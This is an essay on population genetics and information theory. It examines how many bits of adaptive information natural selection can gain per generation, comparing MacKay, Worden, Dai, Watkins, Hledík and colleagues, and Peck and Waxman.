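Much of the case that evolution is a poor designer doesn't depend on a limit in bits. In a December 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader named Jeff complained that Yudkowsky kept calling evolution slow based on mathematics that holds only without sex. Yudkowsky answered that his estimate came from how long evolution had taken on Earth, not from a calculation. By then he accepted that one death can remove several mutations, though he still wanted to reconcile MacKay with Worden and Kimura. The historical record shows that complex adaptations took a very long time, but not how much of the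 delay came from selection itself and how much from rare mutations or a lack of pressure to change.

Evolution also has no foresight. Selection cannot favour a part for the use it will have once ten others exist, whereas an engineer can plan all eleven together. This limit does not depend on how many bits selection gains per generation.

A single new allele spreads slowly with or without sex. An allele that gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage takes about 1,800 generations to go from one copy to nearly everyone in a population of 10,000. A manufacturer, by contrast, can put an improvement into every unit of the next model.

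Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, identifies another source of waste. The animals of each generation perform many billions of steps of learning during their lives, and the results are lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success only slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation. Pope argues that human evolution is therefore a bad analogy for training AI systems, where learning does not restart in this way.

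A search without foresight can produce complex designs if it keeps the parts that work. Potter describes a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur that began with simple components such as a NAND gate, a basic element of digital circuits. The program combined components at random and saved the useful results to use in further combinations. It eventually produced a circuit that adds four-bit numbers.

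## What the bits measure and whether the assumptions hold

Yudkowsky first replied to MacKay's preprint by saying that it counted a different kind of bit. Later in the comments on *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Wei Dai posed a puzzle that shows how the counts of two kinds of bit can differ.

### One bit of help on a test

Alice faces a test of M true/false questions and knows none of the answers, so she can expect to get M/2 of them right by guessing. Bob has stolen the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises by half a mark. He does better by telling her whether "true" or "false" is more common, so that she can give that answer to every question. The number of true answers has a standard deviation of √M/2, so her expected score rises by an amount of order √M. If the teacher balances the trues and falses,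 Alice and Bob can still agree on a random string of answers beforehand, and Bob can tell her whether to use it or its opposite.

With 100 questions, Alice can expect about 54 right answers. (Dai's formula gives 55 because it uses the standard deviation where it should use the average deviation, which is 20 per cent smaller.) But she doesn't know which of her answers are right. An answer that is right with probability q is worth 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the remaining uncertainty. At 54 per cent this is 0.0046 bits, so 100 answers carry about 0.46 bits. A longer test gives the same total, because Alice's edge on each question shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of questions, and the value of an answer depends on the square of the edge. The extra marks, however, grow as √M.

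Yudkowsky had already made this objection to Dai's defence of MacKay, saying that ten bits that each have a 60 per cent chance of being correct are not six bits of information. Dai calculated that they carry 0.29 bits.

The objection holds for the early generations in MacKay's model. With 100 million sites, MacKay's formula gives 9,000 bits for the first generation's gain of about 3,100 good sites. But each site is then only 50.003 per cent likely to be good, and G(1 − h(f)), which allows for this uncertainty, gives a total of 0.28 bits. The next generation starts from the improved population, though, and doubling every site's excess over 50 per cent quadruples the information. While f is still close to 1/2, MacKay's sine curve gives a total of about 0.28t² bits after t generations. The average passes one bit per generation by the fourth generation.

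| Generations of selection (100 million sites) | Bits by MacKay's count | Bits after allowing for unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 28 |
| 100 | 900,000 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 million | 280,000 |
| 10,000 | 66 million | 26 million |
| 25,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

After about 2.5√G generations every site is good, so no unreliability remains and both counts give G bits. MacKay's count greatly overstates the early gains, but his average of about 0.4√G bits per generation is correct for his model.

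When half the children are removed, an observer learns one bit from hearing whether a particular child survived, but the full list of survivors can convey nearly 2N bits, or 1,994 bits when N is 1,000. Dai made this counting argument in 2007. Yudkowsky answered that it measures what an observer could read from a message deliberately encoded in the choice of survivors, and that this information need not end up in the allele frequencies. Dai later conceded that the argument "isn't really relevant".

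Yudkowsky had a point, because the same count applies to an asexual population, which gains only about one bit per generation. The count shows that halving a population does not by itself impose a one-bit limit. How much of the capacity a population uses depends on how it reproduces. MacKay's sexual population of 1,000, with 1,000 sites, uses about 13 bits per generation.

### Fitness as a sum

Worden grants that the results follow from MacKay's model but attacks the model itself, above all its assumption that fitness is a sum over sites. If the sites are DNA bases, the assumption implies that a good base and a bad one could trade places without affecting how well a protein works. But a protein has to fold into the right shape, which depends on its whole sequence. If the sites are genes, the problem is that genes work in chains. The Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that cells use to extract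 energy, needs a working enzyme at every step. Fitness is then at least a product of the genes' contributions, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

MacKay's equations still hold if fitness is a product over sites instead of a sum, as long as every good site multiplies fitness by the same factor. The child with the most good sites is still the fittest, so the ranking of the children stays the same and truncation selection picks the same parents. Factors of zero do cause trouble, because when one broken gene kills its carrier, the state of the other genes no longer matters. Similarly, if a chain of enzymes does nothing until the last one works, selection cannot favour partial progress.

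MacKay assumed only that fitness is "locally a roughly linear function of the genome", meaning that many small changes are available and their effects roughly add up. This is plausible for many traits, since Hledík and colleagues report that genome studies commonly find traits influenced by many sites of small effect. But going from half the sites good to all of them good is too large a change to count as local, so the assumption supports a burst of fast improvement better than it supports the whole process.

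Worden also objects that a sum over G sites has only about G possible values, so fitness could convey only about log₂ G bits about the phenotype. That would follow if the values were equally common among possible genomes, but only one genome in 2^G has the top score. Knowing that an animal has that score therefore identifies its entire genome, which takes G bits.

Worden also considers a trait that needs 40 bits of new design, such as an organ for sensing electric fields, and gives a fish 20 per cent more offspring. Only about one fish in 10¹² would have it by chance, so it must evolve in steps. There might, for example, be ten steps of four bits, each giving 2 per cent more offspring. One fish in 16 has the first four bits by chance, and this group needs about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten steps therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.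 Worden argues that sex might help new steps to appear but cannot make them spread faster.

Worden is right about the spread, and no single allele spreads faster than the doubling limit in MacKay's model either. But 0.03 bits is the rate for one trait, and MacKay's result is the total for all traits. If a thousand such traits evolved at the same time, the species would gain about 30 bits per generation. Fitness would need a standard deviation of up to about a third of its average, which is large but not impossible. MacKay's rate also doesn't imply that the whole 40-bit trait could evolve in one generation, as Worden supposes it does.

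Additivity fails more seriously when the best base at one site depends on the bases at other sites. In the extreme case of the NK model that Peck and Waxman describe, a population that starts from a random genome of five million bases stops improving after about 17 mutations, because it has reached a local optimum, a genome that any single change makes worse. For a genome of L bases, about one in 3L + 1 possible genomes is a local optimum, so reaching one narrows down the possibilities by about 24 bits. If the sites didn't interact, the same population would reach the single best genome, which would narrow them down by ten million bits.

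These populations start with identical genomes, so recombination has no variation to act on, but more variation would not necessarily let them escape a local optimum. Peck and Waxman prove that a local optimum can persist indefinitely even in an infinite sexual population in which every other genome is present at a low frequency. It persists as long as no genome that differs from the common one at m sites is 2^(m−1) or more times as fit. A rare genome nearly always mates with the common one, and only one child in 2^m inherits all m differences. A combination of ten changes would therefore have to be at least 512 times as fit to spread. In an infinite asexual population, any fitter combination would spread. So the mixing that produces MacKay's fast rate can hinder adaptation when sites interact strongly.

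### Truncation selection and Haldane's cost

Haldane estimated that a species could replace about one allele every 300 generations. In 1968 Kimura argued that proteins had changed much faster, and that most of the changes must therefore have spread by chance. In the same year John Maynard Smith and John Sved separately used truncation selection to answer Haldane. Under truncation selection, each failure to breed removes many bad alleles at once, so the species does not need a separate set of failures for each replacement.

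Measuring genetic load against an ideal animal also exaggerates it. Suppose that 1,000 sites each have a good version in half the population, and each good version raises fitness by 1 per cent. An animal with all 1,000 would have about 145 times as many offspring as one with 500, which no mammal could manage. But the chance of such an animal being born is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of good versions per animal would have a standard deviation of about 16, and an animal two standard deviations above average would have about 37 per cent more offspring than an average one. Hledík and colleagues therefore measure load against the fittest genotype actually present in the population.

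In nature, there is no sharp cutoff for breeding, and who breeds depends heavily on luck. Suppose each individual's score is its number of good sites plus a random amount for luck, the top-scoring half breeds, and luck accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in scores. MacKay's derivation then gives a gain about an eighth as large, around 500 bits per generation instead of 4,000 for 100 million sites. The gain still grows as √G if luck's share of the variation stays constant, but the population has to be larger for such weak selection to outweigh chance.

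### Relative and absolute fitness

MacKay thought Worden got a different answer because their models treat reproductive success differently. In MacKay's model, an animal's success depends on how it compares with its rivals, whereas in Worden's, the genotype alone determines its chance of having children. Worden calls this difference "a red herring" that has little effect on his results.

In MacKay's model, the one-bit limit can return even with sex and independent sites if an animal's number of offspring doesn't depend on its rivals. Suppose that an animal with half its sites good just replaces itself, and that a perfect one has twice as many offspring. Spreading this twofold difference over the G/2 sites that separate them gives each good site an advantage of about 1.39/G. Selection raises F in each generation by this advantage times the variance of F, which is Gf(1 − f) when the sites are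 independent. The G cancels out, so F rises by at most 0.35 sites per generation. By MacKay's count, the gain is 2(1 − f) bits, which starts at exactly one bit and then falls.

Ranking avoids this limit because an animal only has to beat its current rivals. The standard for breeding rises as the population improves, and each good site keeps an advantage of order 1/√G. Contests for mates or territory work roughly this way. A commenter on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* noted that in sexual selection the winners' gains balance the losers' losses, so selection can be strong without shrinking the population. Surviving a cold winter or developing from an embryo is closer to Worden's assumption. Most species face both kinds of selection, so MacKay's explanation identifies a real difference but doesn't show that his own assumption is more realistic.

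### The supply of variation

MacKay's population starts with both versions of every site equally common, but real populations are far more uniform. When mutation and chance alone determine the variation, two genomes differ at a fraction of about 2Nm of their sites. With a population size N of 10,000 and a mutation rate m of 10⁻⁸, they differ at about 20,000 sites out of 100 million. Putting this variation into MacKay's formula reduces the gain from about 3,100 good sites per generation to about 62, even if every difference affects fitness.

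Selection also uses up this variation, and the rate then depends on new mutations. If one new mutation in 10,000 is helpful and gives an advantage of 1 per cent, the same population, with 10,000 new mutations per generation, produces one helpful mutation per generation on average. Each has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early loss by accident, so one reaches fixation about every 50 generations. That is 0.02 bits per generation if each site counts for at most one bit. These proportions are only illustrative, but they show how a sexual species could evolve slowly for most of its history and still respond quickly when its environment changes and makes existing variation useful.

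Linkage, the tendency of neighbouring sites to be inherited together, matters less than it might seem. Dai pointed out that a species with 100 chromosomes that never exchanged pieces could still remove about ten harmful mutations per genome each generation, instead of one, because whole chromosomes are shuffled independently. Strong selection is a more serious problem. In simulations of finite populations by Hledík and colleagues, good alleles became more or less common depending on which other alleles happened to accompany them, and extremely strong selection removed so much variation that recombination became ineffective.

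Dai also accused Worden's 1995 paper of assuming that chromosomes do not mix. The passages Dai quoted do discuss mixing, but they give only a plausibility argument that it always reduces the information in the population. Even if that is true, the one-bit limit could still fail, because mixing does not need to add information itself. It restores the variation that the next round of selection can use.

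### Other measures of information

Watkins defines information differently from MacKay but uses a similar model. In the fruit-fly thought experiment, the breeder picks one of the 2^G possible genomes as her ideal and always breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. The information is how much can be learned about her choice from one fly, once selection and mutation have reached a balance. With sex, it approaches 0.115/m² bits, where m is the mutation rate, or about 115,000 bits at a rate of 0.001. Without sex, it grows only as (log N)/m, however strong the selection.

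Watkins's proof assumes additive fitness and lets every site in a child come from a different parent. When he simulated ordinary two-parent mating, the capacity was somewhat lower. Reaching the full capacity also requires more than about 1/(4m) individuals and a genome much longer than 0.04/m² sites. At m = 10⁻⁸, that means more than about 25 million individuals and a genome far longer than any real one. Most sites in such a genome are only slightly more likely to be good than bad, so each holds little information, and the total is large because there are so many sites. The theorem supports MacKay's claim that a sexual species can maintain on the order of 1/m² bits. It doesn't support or contradict his √G rate, because it covers only how much information the population can hold, not how fast the population gains it.

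Hledík and colleagues do limit the rate, and without assuming additivity or truncation. They compare the probability of each state the population might reach with selection, ψ, and without it, φ. The information D is the sum of ψ log₂(ψ/φ) over all the states, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a population of constant size N, they prove that

gain in D per generation ≤ kNC

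where k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the average of w log₂ w, where w is an individual's fitness relative to the population's mean. If half the population breeds equally and the other half not at all, C is one bit. The limit for a sexual species is then 2N bits per generation, close to Dai's count.

The proof uses C to measure, in bits, how far choosing each parent by fitness departs from choosing at random. The information in the population's final state cannot exceed the total of these bits over all the parents chosen. Forcing an allele from one copy to fixation in a single generation yields only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection, which slightly shifts the odds of an outcome that chance might have produced anyway, can yield up to N bits per unit. Calculations that left out chance did not include this more efficient kind of selection.

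The theorem permits the √G rate in any population that is not too small, but it does not show that any species reaches it. It also does not explain the advantage of sex, since it allows an asexual population N bits per generation. Because the phenotype cannot contain more information than the population's genomes, the theorem also limits information in the phenotype, the kind Worden cared about, but far more loosely than his own bound. Hledík and colleagues calculate that with a population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, their limit would allow about 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, partly because changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

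Peck and Waxman reject both Kimura's measure and the one used by Hledík and colleagues, because a site with two possible versions can hold at most one bit and both measures can exceed that. Kimura's formula gives ten bits for fixing an allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 1,024, and the measure used by Hledík and colleagues can exceed one bit if mutation produces one version more often than the other. This is a fault for Peck and Waxman's purpose, which is to measure how much can be learned from an organism about what it takes to survive in its environment, but not necessarily for Kimura's measure of how far selection has moved a population. MacKay's count meets their requirement because its baseline of 1/2 limits each site to one bit.

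Their own measure is within four bits of log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and Q is the number of types at least as fit as the one being measured. In MacKay's model, a perfect genome scores G bits, and one in which a fraction f of the sites are good scores about G(1 − h(f)), as in the last column of the table above. The average of 0.4√G bits per generation therefore also holds under this stricter measure, provided MacKay's other assumptions hold.
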